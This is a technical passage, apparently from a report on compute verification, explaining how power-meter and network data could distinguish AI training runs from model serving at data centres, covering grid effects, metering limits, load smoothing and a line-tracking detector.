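Loads that are correlated over a whole day may not be aligned within a second, and detecting training steps depends on timing at that shorter scale. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coordination between data centres and power grids, distinguishes correlated loads from synchronised ones. A heatwave makes a city use more air conditioning, but millions of compressors still switch on and off at different times. On typical residential lines, this staggering keeps the combined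 peak 30% to 70% below the sum of the individual peaks.

Served models are probably similar. Replicas are all busy in the afternoon, but their prefill pulses need not coincide, so the daily cycle can produce a large overall correlation between replicas and almost none at the frequency of a training step. A training run shows the opposite pattern, because its load varies little from hour to hour but rises and falls on all its chips together every second or so.

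Correlation between replicas on the scale of seconds is harder to estimate. It could arise when one customer sends a large group of requests that the operator spreads over many replicas at once. Wilkins and colleagues warn that production traffic is more strongly correlated than their simulation assumes, and that agents could add to this because one finished request can trigger several more. As the table for 16,000 chips shows, a correlation of just 0.01 at the frequencies of interest would more than quadruple the fluctuation from serving. To measure the correlation, a verifier would need recordings from real serving sites at a resolution much finer than 15 minutes.

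### Several training jobs on one site

A site may divide its chips among several training jobs. Kimpson and colleagues note that step frequency differs from run to run. The jobs therefore produce separate spectral lines, and their swings partly cancel in the total.

If ten independent jobs share the 16,000 chips equally, each fluctuates by 320 kilowatts. The total fluctuation is 320 × √10 kilowatts, or about 1 megawatt, a third of what one large job would produce. Each job's line has a tenth of the amplitude that the large job's line would have. A verifier would therefore notice ten small jobs more easily by measuring total fluctuation than by looking for a single strong line.

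Serving can also share the site with training. The power draw of a training job on a tenth of the chips would fluctuate by 320 kilowatts, nearly five times as much as that of 1,800 independent eight-chip serving replicas on the rest. If each replica used 320 chips instead, serving would fluctuate by about 430 kilowatts, more than the training job. To match the fluctuation from serving, training would need about 350 chips with the small replicas and about 2,100 with the large ones. A test that searches for a narrow line in the power spectrum should be able to find even smaller training jobs, because the serving noise is spread over many frequencies.

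Jobs with similar step times are harder to separate. Two equal jobs at 0.50 and 0.51 Hz drift in and out of alignment every 100 seconds, so their combined swing grows and shrinks. A record longer than 100 seconds could in principle show two spectral lines, but not if jitter is large. With 10% jitter, the formula that Kimpson and colleagues use gives each line a width of about 0.03 Hz, three times the gap between them.

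Two jobs with exactly the same step time keep a fixed offset. If they start together, their swings add fully. If one starts half a step after the other, their main spectral lines cancel, while their lines at twice that frequency add. A verifier could then mistake two jobs with four-second steps for one job with two-second steps.

Coherent addition can extend beyond one site. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) points out that if one training job runs across several campuses, every campus follows the same step. Signals take about 5 ms to travel 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre, a small part of a one-second step. A verifier with meters at two sites could compare their step frequencies. If the two frequencies drifted together for hours, the sites would very probably be working on the same run.

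### Jobs under a shared power cap

Jobs that share a power supply might not stay independent. Operators often install more chips than the supply could power at full load, because the chips rarely all need their maximum at once. When their total power draw nears a limit, a controller slows the chips down. *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, a theoretical paper from July 2026, argues that such a controller links otherwise unrelated jobs, because each job's power draw affects the others' speed.

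The direction of the effect depends on how quickly the controller reacts. Suppose jobs A and B have the same step time and A is slightly ahead. Their combined power exceeds the limit only while both are computing. The controller responds after a short delay and slows both jobs for most of this overlap. When A moves on to exchanging gradients, the controller keeps slowing B for the length of the delay. B falls further behind, so the jobs drift apart.

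If the delay is almost as long as a step, the slowdown arrives early in the next step instead, while only A is computing, so A loses time and B catches up. In the model, the controller switches from pushing jobs apart to pulling them together when the delay reaches half a step. Slowing the chips hardly affects a job that is exchanging gradients, because the network limits its speed during that phase. If both phases were affected equally, the controller would slow both jobs equally and their offset would never change.

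For steps of two to six seconds, the changeover comes at a delay of one to three seconds. Controllers that limit power within milliseconds should therefore keep the jobs out of step. Slower controllers, such as Dimmer at the Meta site, are riskier. Dimmer reads the power of each distribution device every second, averages the readings over seven seconds, and reduces GPU power when the average nears the device's limit.

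In the theory, a seven-second average acts like a 3.5-second delay, but it also weakens the swing that the controller responds to. Only about 13% of a four-second swing would remain, so jobs with four-second steps would barely affect one another. With 20-second steps, 81% would remain, but the jobs should drift apart because 3.5 seconds is far less than half a step. Jobs with steps of 8 to 10 seconds look most likely to synchronise. They would need only another 0.5 to 1.5 seconds of delay to start doing so, and 14% to 37% of the swing would remain. But the theory applies best when the limit is holding power down most of the time. Dimmer acts only when a device reaches about 97% of its limit, and a limit that rarely takes effect links the jobs much more weakly.

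Jobs with similar step times also synchronise more easily. Near-identical jobs, such as many fine-tuning runs of the same model, are the most at risk because their natural rhythms differ so little that a weak effect can keep them in step. Once synchronised, a group can stay that way even after the conditions that caused it have eased.

The paper tests these predictions by simulating 300 to 400 jobs under one limit. It measures synchronisation on a scale from 0, for jobs spread evenly through the step, to 1, for jobs all at the same point in it. The score averaged 0.03 over most of the delays at which the theory predicts that jobs repel one another, and 0.86 where it predicts that they attract. When the jobs repelled one another, the total fluctuated 16% to 35% less than it would have with independent jobs.

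Simulated jobs with very similar step times and a delay of a quarter of a step settled into three groups spaced a third of a step apart. The site's total then had a strong line at three times the step frequency and almost none at the step frequency. That line grew in proportion to the number of jobs, as if they had all been in step.

These simulations are a good check on the mathematics because they solve the original equations without the approximations used in the analysis. They are not evidence that real jobs behave this way, since the equations rest on assumptions about how the controller and the jobs respond. The paper contains no data from a facility. It proposes a simple experiment: an operator would run two jobs under one limit, vary the delay and observe whether the jobs drift together or apart.

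Synchronisation would also matter less at a site with few jobs. It multiplies the fluctuation of N independent jobs by up to √N, which is 1.7 for three jobs and about 3 for ten. But a verifier could still mistake ten synchronised jobs for one run on ten times as many chips, which would be a serious error under an agreement that limits the size of each run. The operator could prevent this mistake by giving the jobs slightly different step times. This would reduce throughput by roughly the same percentage as the change in step time, according to the paper.

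### Training swings in the field

Small-scale measurements support the rule of coherent addition. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) plots the power of eight servers training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at Sustainable Metal Cloud, a commercial provider. The curves have the square-cornered shape that the two-phase model assumes, with regular drops across all eight servers.

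The best evidence that the swings reach much larger systems comes from operators. Meta, whose 150 MW site has about 83,000 GPUs, tried to smooth them out with software that gives the GPUs dummy work during pauses. In measurements from a region-scale cluster, the swings disappeared when the software was running, which is strong evidence that pauses in training caused them.

Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have also published production data. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, describes large power swings during synchronous jobs on tens of thousands of GPUs, and the swings grow with the size of the job. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, these measurements show swings of tens of megawatts per data centre, with most of their energy between 0.2 and 3 Hz. In a post of the same title on Microsoft's Azure blog, BrijeshW (2025) lists stabilising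 the load on the utility among the technical problems Microsoft had to solve to run its largest supercomputers.

The depth of the drop is uncertain because "tens of megawatts" could describe either a fall to idle or a much smaller drop. Chaudhary and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s falling from full power to idle would cause a 66.7 MW swing at the grid connection, allowing for 10% losses on the way to the chips. A 30% drop would cause a swing of about 23 MW. *EasyRider*, citing other work, puts the loss of load at up to 80–95% within a fraction of a second, which is close to a complete stop. Published traces marked with the number of active GPUs would show how deep the drop is, at least for the jobs they covered.

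Evidence from the grid is less specific. CIGRE USNC's *NGN Webinar* (2025), from the US branch of an association of power engineers, lists events up to May 2025, including a "compute load oscillation event" in the area of ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, and a data centre oscillation event at Dominion, a utility in Virginia. It gives no cause or frequency for either. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* cites monitoring reports of oscillations near 1 Hz, which are a better match for training.

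An oscillation on the grid can match the frequency of a training run and still have another cause. Chaudhary and colleagues describe one at 0.25 Hz that began at a steam turbine in Florida in 2019. It swung by 200 MW at the source, was still 50 MW in New England and lasted 18 minutes. A training run with four-second steps would have the same frequency. A verifier would therefore need a meter on the site's own supply to attribute an oscillation to the site with confidence.

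Data centres can also disturb the grid when they aren't training models. The same list includes two events at Dominion in which several data centres disconnected, with each event removing about 1,500 MW of load. Bashir and colleagues describe one in July 2024, when a transmission fault in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 MW of voltage-sensitive load to disconnect within seconds. The disconnection shows how sensitive the equipment was to voltage, but it can't be used to infer what work the chips were doing.

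The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has responded to both kinds of problem. Certrec's *NERC Level 2 Industry Recommendation*, a compliance firm's summary of a NERC alert, lists regular ramping and rapid changes within a minute among the characteristics of large loads. NERC's *Risk Mitigation for Emerging Large Loads* (2026) advises planners to consider detailed simulations where a large load is near big turbine generators, particularly if its power fluctuates at 5 to 60 Hz. Training steps usually repeat more slowly than that, but multiples of the step frequency and faster patterns within a step can reach this range. NERC also notes that most models for planning power supplies use intervals of hours or minutes, which would hide such changes. Its advice shows that the industry takes the risk seriously, but it is not a measurement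 of training.

Several other grid sources describe what engineers expect. *Large Data Center Load Study Considerations* (2025), a slide deck from the energy systems group ESIG, names variable power as the key feature of training sites and describes serving in terms of distributed user requests. Bashir and colleagues argue that distribution units, substations and the grid connection all experience the same synchronised change during training, and they describe serving load as smooth, with a daily pattern. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* suggests only that serving may involve fewer synchronised servers and so cause smaller fluctuations. It also refers to a lack of real-world data on how data centres' power demand fluctuates.

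Grid operators' rules may lead to more data. Chatterjee (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, a presentation from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports that several North American operators and utilities, including ERCOT, have proposed limits on oscillations from large loads. Some of these limits apply to the peak-to-peak swing within a frequency band. Checking them would require fast, continuous measurements of these loads, which could also show how much serving sites fluctuate at the frequencies of training steps.

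## How power equipment and meters alter the signal

Power swings from the chips pass through several pieces of equipment before they reach a facility meter, which averages them over time. Ordinary power equipment has little effect on the swings from training steps that last a second or more. A slow meter can erase these swings almost completely, and equipment that protects the grid from power swings can greatly reduce them.

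### From the chip to the grid connection

Utilities typically deliver power to a large site at 13.8 kilovolts, and *EasyRider* describes the stages that bring it down to the one volt or so at which a processor runs. A substation lowers the voltage first. The power then goes through uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), whose batteries keep the site running during an outage, and through distribution units that divide it among the racks. Power supplies at the rack convert it to direct current, and regulators beside each chip lower the voltage to its final level.

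Most stages of the power equipment store very little energy, which limits how much they can smooth swings in the chips' power draw. To smooth a swing, a stage has to absorb the surplus when the chips suddenly draw less and supply the shortfall from stored energy when they draw more.

| Equipment | What it smooths | Effect on a step of 1 second or more |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators near the chip | Changes shorter than about 1 ms | None |
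| Rack power supplies | Peaks of about 50 ms, in most designs | Very small |
| Extra capacitors in GB300 racks, a recent AI system | Changes of up to 60 ms | Very small |
| UPS | Normally nothing, since its batteries are for outages | None |
| Transformers and cables | Practically nothing at these speeds | None |
| Site battery, if there is one | Slow changes in the site's total | Depends on its controls |

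The 50 ms peaks occur because a GPU can briefly exceed its rated power. Choukse and colleagues say engineers usually design racks to stop these peaks at the power supplies, though some designs may let them through. Capacitors that can cover 60 ms should also absorb much of the variation between decode steps, which often last about 10 ms.

Kimpson and colleagues assume in their main simulation that the equipment between the chips and the meter passes the power signal unchanged. This is a reasonable starting point for training steps, because operators have recorded swings of tens of megawatts at whole sites. But the researchers point out that confirming what reaches an outside sensor requires measuring at the chips and at an external meter simultaneously. Real equipment might also suppress a narrow band of frequencies, which could happen to include the frequency of the training steps.

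### What averaging removes

Most meters report the average power over some window of time. If a swing completes a whole number of cycles within the window, its highs and lows cancel and the reading doesn't change. If the window covers only a small part of a cycle, the reading follows the swing closely. For a smooth wave of frequency f and a window of τ seconds, the share of the wave's amplitude that remains is

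|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

A 1-second average removes a 1 Hz line completely, because sin(π) is zero. It also removes the weaker lines at 2 Hz, 3 Hz and so on, so the averaged data contain no periodic signal from a run with one-second steps. A run with six-second steps keeps about 95% of the amplitude of its main line, which is at 0.17 Hz.

A 1-minute average leaves almost nothing of either. The sine is never larger than 1, so the remaining share can't exceed 1/(πfτ), which is about 3% for six-second steps and 11% for 20-second steps like those in Meta's largest tests.

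Averaging shrinks training and serving fluctuations at the same frequency by the same proportion, so a partly weakened training line stands out from the serving noise around it as much as before. An analyst who knows the averaging window can also scale the weakened frequencies back up. This works until the signal is lost in the meter's own noise, which in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation has about 10,000 times less spectral power than the serving fluctuations. Scaling can't recover a frequency that averaging has removed completely.

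### Sampling and aliasing

A meter's sampling rate, which is how often it produces a reading, affects the signal separately from averaging. A meter can tell frequencies apart only up to half its sampling rate, a limit called the Nyquist frequency. Faster swings, which can include decode steps on a slow meter, show up at a false, lower frequency, an effect called aliasing. For example, a meter that takes one instantaneous reading per second catches a 0.9 Hz swing a tenth of a cycle earlier each time, so the readings trace out a 0.1 Hz wave. In general, the false frequency is the distance from the true frequency to the nearest multiple of the sampling rate.

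Engineers normally prevent aliasing by filtering out everything above the Nyquist frequency before sampling, but a verifier may be better off without this filter. With two readings a second and no filter, a step frequency of 1.3 Hz appears at 0.7 Hz. The verifier can still tell from this that something at the site repeats regularly, whereas a sharp filter would remove the signal.

However, the verifier can't tell whether the true frequency is 0.7 or 1.3 Hz. A second meter with a different sampling rate would distinguish the two. At 2.5 readings a second, a 1.3 Hz swing appears at 1.2 Hz, while a 0.7 Hz swing still appears at 0.7 Hz.

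Aliasing does little to reveal training steps in one-minute averages. Suppose a run's steps take 6.1 seconds, so that 9.84 of them fit into a minute. About 1.6% of the swing would survive the averaging, as a slow wave that repeats every six minutes. If the steps became 1% longer, the wave would repeat every four minutes. Ordinary drift in step length would therefore spread the remaining signal over a range of periods.

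### The slowest meter that still works

Kimpson and colleagues varied the meter in their simulation to find out how good it has to be, and counted how many five-minute records of training their test still detected. They set the test to wrongly flag 1% of the records that did not contain the main training run. The standard meter took 20 readings a second with no averaging, and they usually changed one setting at a time.

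| Change | Share of training records detected |
|---|---|
| 2, 5 or 10 readings a second | Close to 1 |
| 1 reading a second | 0.33 |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds | No better than chance |
| Average over 0.5 seconds | 0.94 |
| Average over 1 second | 0.32 |
| Supply path removes half of the swing in a narrow band | Lower by at most 0.02 |
| Supply path removes 90–100% of the swing at 1.0–1.2 Hz | 0.45–0.63 |

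The authors expect verifiers to use a meter that takes ten readings a second, which would therefore be well above the minimum. For a meter with a sharp anti-aliasing filter, they put that minimum at about 3.4 readings a second instead of two.

The sudden failure at one reading a second probably comes mostly from aliasing. At that rate, step frequencies from 0.7 to 1.3 Hz appear below 0.3 Hz, where the test doesn't search. 60% of the simulated runs have step frequencies between 0.7 and 1.3 Hz, and the test missed 67%. With the 1-second average, the test probably fails because it compares each frequency with the typical level across its search range. Averaging removes almost everything near 1 Hz, so a line there falls below that level.

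These limits apply to steps near one second. Kimpson and colleagues simulated step frequencies of 0.5 to 1.5 Hz. In the middle of that range, their minimum requirement is two readings per step, with averaging over half a step. If the same proportions hold elsewhere, a run with 20-second steps needs a reading only every 10 seconds, while a small model with 0.41-second steps needs about five readings a second. Longer steps also require longer records, since five minutes contain 300 one-second steps but only 15 steps of 20 seconds.

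Long steps may be common in practice. *EasyRider* finds that the largest dips come about every 22 seconds in a trace based on production data from Choukse and colleagues. A verifier who searched only near 1 Hz might miss this main rhythm, although the same data also fluctuate strongly at 0.2 to 3 Hz.

The sweep also assumes an operator who isn't hiding anything, and its simulated meter records power with unlimited precision. The meter's random error is about 0.5% of the average reading, which is an illustrative value.

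### Smoothing the load for the grid

Operators have good reasons, unrelated to verification, to smooth training power. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, compare a 40 MW training cluster with a modern 200 MW gas turbine. The turbine may be able to change its output by only 0.5 MW per second, while the cluster's power fell at up to 193.7 MW per second after a fault. Regular power swings can also match natural frequencies of the grid. Choukse and colleagues place these frequencies below 1 Hz for long transmission lines, at about 1 to 2.5 Hz between neighbouring generators, and from about 7 to over 100 Hz for turbine shafts.

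One way to smooth the load is to give GPUs extra work whenever their power draw drops. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that checks each GPU's activity every millisecond and runs matrix multiplications during pauses. It can hold a GPU at its full rated power, which would remove the drop, and it slows training by less than 5%. But the extra work wastes energy, the monitoring occupies many CPUs, and a fault in Firefly can crash the training job. Meta similarly runs dummy work on idle GPUs.

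Chips can also smooth their own power draw. NVIDIA's GB200 chips have settings for how fast power may rise or fall, how low it may go, and how long it stays at that floor after work stops. The floor can be at most 90% of rated power. If a chip's power would otherwise drop by 30% in each step, a 90% floor reduces the drop to 10%, and the training line keeps about a third of its strength. Choukse and colleagues simulated a 90% floor on their production trace and found that it increased energy use by 10.5%.

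Even with the floor, power can still vary by at least 20% of the rated value, because brief peaks reach 110% of it. The floor alone would therefore not satisfy a utility that allowed a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW. The feature also wears the chip, and a built-in counter tracks the wear. In August 2025, Choukse and colleagues were still waiting for data from real training jobs on how long the chip lasts with the feature in use.

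Storage avoids the wasted work. A battery charges while the chips communicate and discharges while they compute, which also lowers the site's peak demand. Jensen and colleagues put a battery and fast electronics into a rack's power supply to make an active filter, which measures changes in the rack's power and cancels them. Slow changes pass through and fast ones don't. The share of a swing that remains is roughly

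1 / √(1 + (f/f₀)²)

where f₀ is 0.016 Hz in their design. That leaves 1.6% of a 1 Hz swing, 9.5% of a swing from six-second steps and 30% of one from 20-second steps. The filter also limits how fast the rack's draw on the grid can change, to 10% of rated power per second.

The battery can be small. In Jensen and colleagues' formula, the minimum capacity is the largest possible drop in power divided by the ramp setting (here 0.1 per second). A site that falls from 35 to 7 MW needs 280 megajoules, or 78 kilowatt-hours, of battery capacity spread over its racks. The battery should be several times larger than this minimum, because deep discharges wear it out. Weakening 20-second steps as much as one-second steps would take a battery 20 times as large.

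| Method | What it removes | Timescale | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler work | Up to the whole drop | Milliseconds and longer | Meta has used it on a large cluster; Microsoft and its partners built Firefly |
| Power floor in the GPU | Drops below 90% of rated power | Milliseconds and longer | A feature of GB200 chips that operators can switch on |
| Capacitors | Short spikes and dips | Up to 60 ms | Part of GB300 racks |
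| Active filter | About 98% of a 1 Hz swing, 70% of a 0.05 Hz one | Up to tens of seconds | One 10-kilowatt laboratory prototype |
| Site battery | Slow changes in the total | Longer changes | An option for very large sites |

*EasyRider* describes the same 10-kilowatt prototype as Jensen and colleagues. Its parts cost $3,500, and in one test it used 19% less energy than filler work. At that price per watt, the equipment for a GB200 rack would cost less than 1.25% of the price of the rack, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Choukse and colleagues recommend using rack storage to smooth the power swing in each step and the GPUs to smooth the start and end of a job, because storage would need very large batteries to do both.

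Smoothing weakens the training line without changing its frequency, at least if the equipment responds in proportion to the swing in power. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* relies on this property in its model of smoothed training. A filter on every rack would weaken serving fluctuations at the same frequency just as much, so what remains of the line could still be detectable.

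In the 35 MW job, for example, the active filter would reduce the amplitude of the 1 Hz line from 14.4 MW to 230 kW. If the meter takes 20 readings a second and has the noise that Kimpson and colleagues assume, the random error at any one frequency would be about 3 kW after five minutes, so a steady line would stand out clearly. Jitter would narrow the margin, and other equipment at the site would add noise.

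### What grid operators require

Limits on how fast a load may change its power draw vary widely. Song, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *From Grid to Chip*, compared nine grid operators and reported a limit of 10 MW per minute in Alberta and up to 60 MW per minute in Denmark. *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads* calls the existing limits sparse and largely inconsistent, even between utilities on the same grid. An IEEE standard for connecting data centres, P4200, is still in preparation.

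The effect of a ramp limit on the training line depends on how the grid operator measures ramps. A limit of 10 MW per minute, applied at every moment, allows power to change by 0.17 MW per second, so a site with one-second steps could swing by only about 0.08 MW. If the operator instead compared one-minute averages, a site whose power swings by 28 MW every second could still meet the limit, because the averages would hardly change. Choukse and colleagues say that utilities compare planned with actual consumption every 5 to 15 minutes, which is far too infrequent to detect training steps.

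Limits on oscillation apply directly to the power swings that training steps cause. An example rule from Choukse and colleagues would allow at most 20% of the fluctuation's energy to fall between 0.1 and 20 Hz. The grid-aware proposal would instead limit the strength of the spectral line at each multiple of the step frequency, according to how the grid responds to it. Both would leave some of the training line in place, because they are meant to keep the grid stable.

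Compliance could also produce data useful to a verifier. Choukse and colleagues want sites to analyse their own power spectrum continuously and to slow or disconnect equipment if a dangerous frequency appears. A verifier would look for much the same spectral lines, but could not simply trust the operator's records.

### Which side of the storage the meter is on

A battery smooths power only on its grid side, so a meter between the battery and the chips still records the full swing in power. Kimpson and colleagues therefore suggest putting a meter there or on the battery itself. The battery's own power follows the rhythm of training because it has to charge and discharge once per training step to keep the site's draw flat.

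The size of the equipment needed to flatten a site's load completely depends more on power than on stored energy. In the 35 MW example, the battery would have to absorb 19.6 MW during the low phase and supply 8.4 MW during the high phase, but each phase is so short that only 1.6 kilowatt-hours would move in or out per step. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the operator would need electronics large enough for the full swing, the battery would wear, and every cycle would lose some energy. Training would not slow down. An operator might have installed the same equipment to benefit the grid, so a flat load would not be evidence of concealment.

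Verifiers can place meters most easily when the storage serves a whole site or row, but engineers have good reasons to put it in the rack. Choukse and colleagues prefer racks because this also smooths the power drawn through the distribution equipment upstream, and because a failed unit affects only one rack. *EasyRider* adds that operators can buy rack storage as they add racks. Song and colleagues expect more sites to distribute direct current, which makes it easier to connect storage close to the servers.

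A 35 MW site with 100-kilowatt racks has about 350 racks. If each rack contained its own energy storage, the verifier would have to put its meters inside the racks. It might not need to meter them all, since every rack in a synchronous run has the same rhythm. If a tenth of the racks were training, a random sample of 30 would miss all of those only about 4% of the time. This would work only if the operator couldn't predict which racks the verifier would choose, since it could otherwise move the training elsewhere.

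Moving the meter doesn't help against filler work or a power floor. Both make the chips themselves draw steadier power, so the swing is already smaller at the cable that feeds them.

### What traffic counters retain

Network switches count the bytes that pass through each port. Dividing the difference between two readings by the time between them gives an average rate, so the averaging formula applies here too. The count includes bursts between readings, which an instantaneous reading can miss, but it does not show when they happened. Ordinary electricity meters have the same limitation. Bashir and colleagues describe them as recording cumulative use at coarse intervals, while grid monitoring traditionally works on timescales of minutes to hours.

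In the 405-billion-parameter example, each GPU sends nearly 13 gigabytes of gradients every six seconds, possibly in a burst lasting only 0.3 seconds. If a verifier read the counter every five seconds, most readings would contain one burst and every sixth would contain none. The readings would therefore repeat every 30 seconds, a false rhythm caused by aliasing. One-minute readings would stay constant at about 125 gigabytes and would not show the separate steps.

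Slow counters still record how much data each machine sends and receives. The gradient traffic averages about 2 gigabytes per second for each GPU, whereas the text going in and out of a server that answers users is less than a megabyte per second. High traffic alone does not identify training, however, because some serving systems also move a lot of data between servers.

Separate prefill servers, for example, have to send the stored keys and values for each prompt to the servers that decode. For Llama 3 70B, the keys and values for a prompt of 8,192 tokens take up 2.7 gigabytes. At 14 requests a second, an eight-GPU decode server would receive nearly 5 gigabytes per second for each GPU, more than twice the gradient traffic. The direction of the traffic would help to tell the two apart, because the decode server receives far more than it sends, while GPUs that exchange gradients send about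 as much as they receive.

Flow records, such as those Jiang and colleagues used to reconstruct training steps, preserve the timing even if the switch delivers them only once a minute. Network traffic also has no equivalent of a battery to smooth it, although an operator could fill the gaps between bursts with dummy data.

### What each reading interval keeps

The table compares the main features of training and serving at four reading intervals. Its values apply when each reading is an average over the whole interval and no equipment has smoothed the power first. The percentages are the share of the original swing that remains, and "lost" means less than 1%. The percentages for pauses and bursts also depend on any event short enough to fit within one reading falling entirely within it.

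| Feature | 0.1 second | 1 second | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode step, 10–400 Hz | At most 22%; at most 3% at 110 Hz | At most 3% | Lost | Lost |
| Training step of 1 second | 98% | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Training step of 6 seconds | Nearly all | 95% | At most 3% | Lost |
| Training step of 20 seconds | Nearly all | Nearly all | At most 11% | Lost |
| Batch turnover every 2.5–26 seconds | Nearly all | At least 76% | At most 14% | Lost |
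| Two-minute burst of requests | Full shape | Full shape | Height and rough length | 13% of the height |
| Checkpoint pause of 30 seconds | Full depth | Full depth | 50% of the depth | 3% of the depth |
| Ten-minute restart after a failure | Full depth | Full depth | Full depth | 67% of the depth |
| Daily cycle | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |

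## Tests that tell training from serving by timing

A meter that takes ten readings a second captures most of the power swing from a training step of a second or more, so a verifier can search the readings for steps that repeat at regular intervals. Total energy is a weaker guide. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate from measurements on A100 chips that an energy total alone might not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's declared capacity, because the energy per operation varies widely.

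The same researchers, Kimpson and colleagues, built a detector that looks for the step frequency instead. They borrowed the method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches, where analysts also have to follow a faint tone that drifts.

### How the line-tracking detector works

The detector turns five minutes of power readings into a single score. A high score means some constant or slowly moving frequency stood out through most of the record.

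The program first cuts the record into 16-second frames. A new frame starts every 8 seconds, so five minutes of data gives 36 overlapping frames. The program then computes the spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 62.5 mHz apart, which gives 23 frequency bins in the search band of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz. Longer frames would give narrower bins, but the line would have more time to move within each frame. Narrower bins would also help little if jitter is 10%, because a 1 Hz line would then be about 63 mHz wide.

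Next, the program works out how far each bin stands out from the rest of the band in the same frame:

contrast = ln (power in the bin / median power in the band)

A bin at the median has a contrast of 0, a bin with five times the median power has a contrast of 1.6, and bins below the median have negative values. Each frame has its own median, so a site doesn't score higher just because its load rises for a minute.

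Finally, the program looks for the best path, which is a choice of one bin in every frame. A path collects the contrast of each bin it passes through and loses one point for every bin it moves between frames. The score is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ Lⱼ(kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the path's bin in frame j, Lⱼ(kⱼ) is the contrast there, and "max" means the highest value for any path. There are about 10⁴⁹ paths through 36 frames, but the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one quickly. For each bin it keeps only the best path that ends there, and then extends those 23 paths into the next frame.

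This invented example has four frames and three bins, with one record from a training site and one from a serving site. The numbers are contrasts.

| Frame | Training, 0.875 Hz | Training, 0.9375 Hz | Training, 1 Hz | Serving, 0.875 Hz | Serving, 0.9375 Hz | Serving, 1 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.1 | −0.3 | 1.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
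| 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.5 |

In the training record, the line moves from 0.9375 to 1 Hz after the second frame. The frame scores along a path that follows it total 2.1 + 1.9 + 2.2 + 2.0 = 8.2. Subtracting a penalty of 1 for the move leaves 7.2, or 1.8 per frame. A path that stayed at 0.9375 Hz would score 1.15 per frame.

The strongest bins in the serving record add up to 5.0, but a path through all of them would have to move five bins, which would reduce its score to zero. The best path stays at 0.875 Hz and scores 0.73.

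The detector needs a threshold because even pure noise gets a positive score when the program always picks the highest-scoring path. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site serving a model and set the threshold at about 0.91, the score that only 1% of the site's five-minute records exceeded.

The penalty determines how quickly the detector can follow a change. A path can follow a strong line that moves one bin per frame, or about 8 mHz per second. It tends not to follow a brief shift, because moving there and back incurs a penalty of at least two points.

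### Detection rates in simulation

In the simulation, one main job accounts for 90% of the site's peak power. It is a training run in half of the records and a served model in the other half. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the remaining 10% in every record, so both kinds of record contain weak spectral lines, and the detector has to find the strong one.

Kimpson and colleagues scored 200 records of each kind at six levels of drift, which they measure as the standard deviation of the step frequency. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found every training record with up to 0.4 Hz of drift, 99% of those with 0.8 Hz and 96% of those with 1.5 Hz.

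They compared it with a simpler test that averages the spectrum over the record and looks for the tallest peak. That test detected 98% of training records without drift, 59% with 0.1 Hz of drift and 23% with 0.4 Hz, because a drifting line spreads its energy over many frequencies. Another standard test, which needs the line to keep an exact rhythm for the full five minutes, never detected more than 3%, because jitter alone is enough to make it fail.

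Comparing each record with the exact average spectra of simulated training and serving gives an idea of the best possible result, though no verifier would have these spectra for a real site. This comparison detected every training record at every level of drift, so the line tracker misses at most 4% of records that a better test could have caught.

A drift of 0.4 Hz is large for an ordinary run. With that much drift, the step rate of a job with one-second steps would often vary between 0.6 and 1.4 Hz within a few minutes. Most five-minute records of a healthy run should contain little drift, and the simple test would detect most of those as well. The tracker should do better mainly when overheating chips or congested links slow a run down.

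### The simulated serving load

All of these rates come from simulated power. Kimpson and colleagues call the lack of measurements from a site with many chips the main limitation of their work. Their measurements on a single A100 are a poor substitute, because a lone chip doesn't have to wait for others to exchange gradients, so the training step changed its draw of about 370 watts by only 0.4%.

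The researchers based their model of training on published measurements. Their model of serving has weaker support, because they based its form on how serving software schedules requests and did not check the result against measured traces.

The simulated decode noise lies between 0.1 and 4 Hz, but real decode steps typically repeat 10 to 400 times a second, so they should contribute almost nothing to the search band. Real serving power varies at 0.1 to 4 Hz mainly because requests arrive and finish and prompts need prefill. The simulated noise is best understood as a stand-in for those slower changes.

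Kimpson and colleagues deliberately set the noise high, but its strength has little effect on these results. The detector divides by the median of the band, so doubling all the noise would barely change a serving record's score. The noise doesn't hide the training line, because in the simulation a training run replaces the served model completely. The test would be harder at a site that trained on some of its chips and served users on the rest.

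How the noise varies with frequency matters more than how strong it is. The simulated noise is about equally strong across the search band, but real serving noise probably weakens at higher frequencies, because the number of active requests changes over seconds. If its power fell with the inverse square of frequency, the lowest bin, at 0.31 Hz, would have about ten times the power of the middle of the band, a contrast of 2.3 in every frame. A path that stayed in that bin would score well above the threshold of 0.91 without any spectral line. Even if the power fell only in inverse proportion to frequency, the score would be close to the threshold.

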